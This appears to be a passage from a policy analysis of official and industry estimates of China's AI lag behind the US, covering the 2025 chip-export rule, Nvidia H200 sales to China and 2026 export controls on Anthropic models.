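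| American AI developers | Contracts and lighter regulation | Investors' confidence in their lead |
| Supporters of export controls | A reason to tighten the controls | Evidence that the controls work |
| Nvidia | An argument that bans on its chips are pointless | Confidence in its technical lead |
| The White House | Support for its AI policies | Credit for keeping America ahead |

All of them can gain from either answer, so knowing who made an estimate isn't enough to tell which way it might be biased. Knowing which decision that person was trying to influence is more useful.

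People also disagree about what the gap means. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief that the first country to reach human-level AI will gain a permanent advantage. In the models, that belief raises enmity, because losing the race looks almost as bad as disaster. An accurate estimate of a six-month gap could therefore alarm a government that holds this belief but be harmless in one that doesn't.

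### May 2025: the worldwide chip rule

In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on worldwide chip exports. The next month, White House AI adviser David Sacks said China was "maybe" three to six months behind the United States and warned that too much regulation could hurt American innovation, as Alper reported for Reuters. The White House later clarified that he was referring to models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. The Japan Times reported that Sacks put China at most two years behind in chip design.

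Sacks also defended dropping the rule, arguing that strict limits on sales to allies would push them towards Chinese technology, according to another TrendForce article. He was speaking after the decision, so his remarks don't show that an estimate caused it.

Three to six months was a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese models trailed American ones, if a little short compared with most others. But it was little help in deciding whether Washington should require licenses for chip sales to other countries. For that decision, officials needed to know how many chips Huawei could export, and a chip design that is two years behind may still be impossible to make in large numbers. Companies that sold chips abroad gained from the end of the licensing rule, and AI developers stood to gain from lighter regulation.

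### December 2025: Nvidia's H200

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. He had concluded that the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), which cited one unnamed person familiar with the discussions.

A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the commerce secretary quoted two reported estimates by officials, that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72 and that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

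The first estimate compares a Huawei system with 384 chips to an Nvidia system with 72. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues against comparing single chips, since Huawei competes by linking many weaker ones. ITIF is right that customers care about the whole system, but Huawei needs more than five times as many chips for each one, so the number it can make matters even more. All the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would fill fewer than 2,400 CloudMatrix systems.

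The second estimate was therefore the important one, and it looks far too high. A few million chips would be at least ten times the Commerce Department's upper estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025, though the department's figure was probably too low. Even the highest figure in the Institute for Progress's later forecast, 160,000 B300-equivalents, equals only 800,000 910Cs if one B300 is worth five 910Cs.

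The high figure, like the Commerce Department's low one, suited the policy at the time, because it made chip sales look harmless. But it also weakened the commercial case for the sales, because Chinese companies with plenty of equally good Huawei systems would have needed Nvidia's less.

Nvidia gained a chance to return to a large market, and the US government was to receive a 25% fee, according to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*. Chinese developers stood to gain a chip with over six times the processing power of the H20, which Nvidia could already sell them, according to calculations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Trump also said the exports would support American jobs. Because there were so many other reasons to allow the sales, the estimates may have been more a justification for the decision than its cause.

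### June 2026: access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios didn't report that the order rested on an estimate of China's progress, but such an estimate would help in judging what the order could achieve.

Officials gave conflicting accounts at the time. Trump said that the United States was "beating China by a lot", while officials told Axios that China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had expected. Trump's claim was too vague to check. Axios's evidence for the officials' account included Arena's web-development ranking, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was second only to Fable. That ranking covers one skill, and CAISI soon afterwards put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall.

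With Fable unavailable, GLM-5.2 was the highest-ranked model for web development that people could still use, so Z.ai probably gained customers. The Japanese company Sakana AI took the opportunity to advertise a system with advanced abilities "without the risk of export controls".

If the order was meant to keep dangerous abilities away from foreign attackers, it could work only until someone else released a model with the same abilities. GLM-5.3, which has some of them, came out that August.
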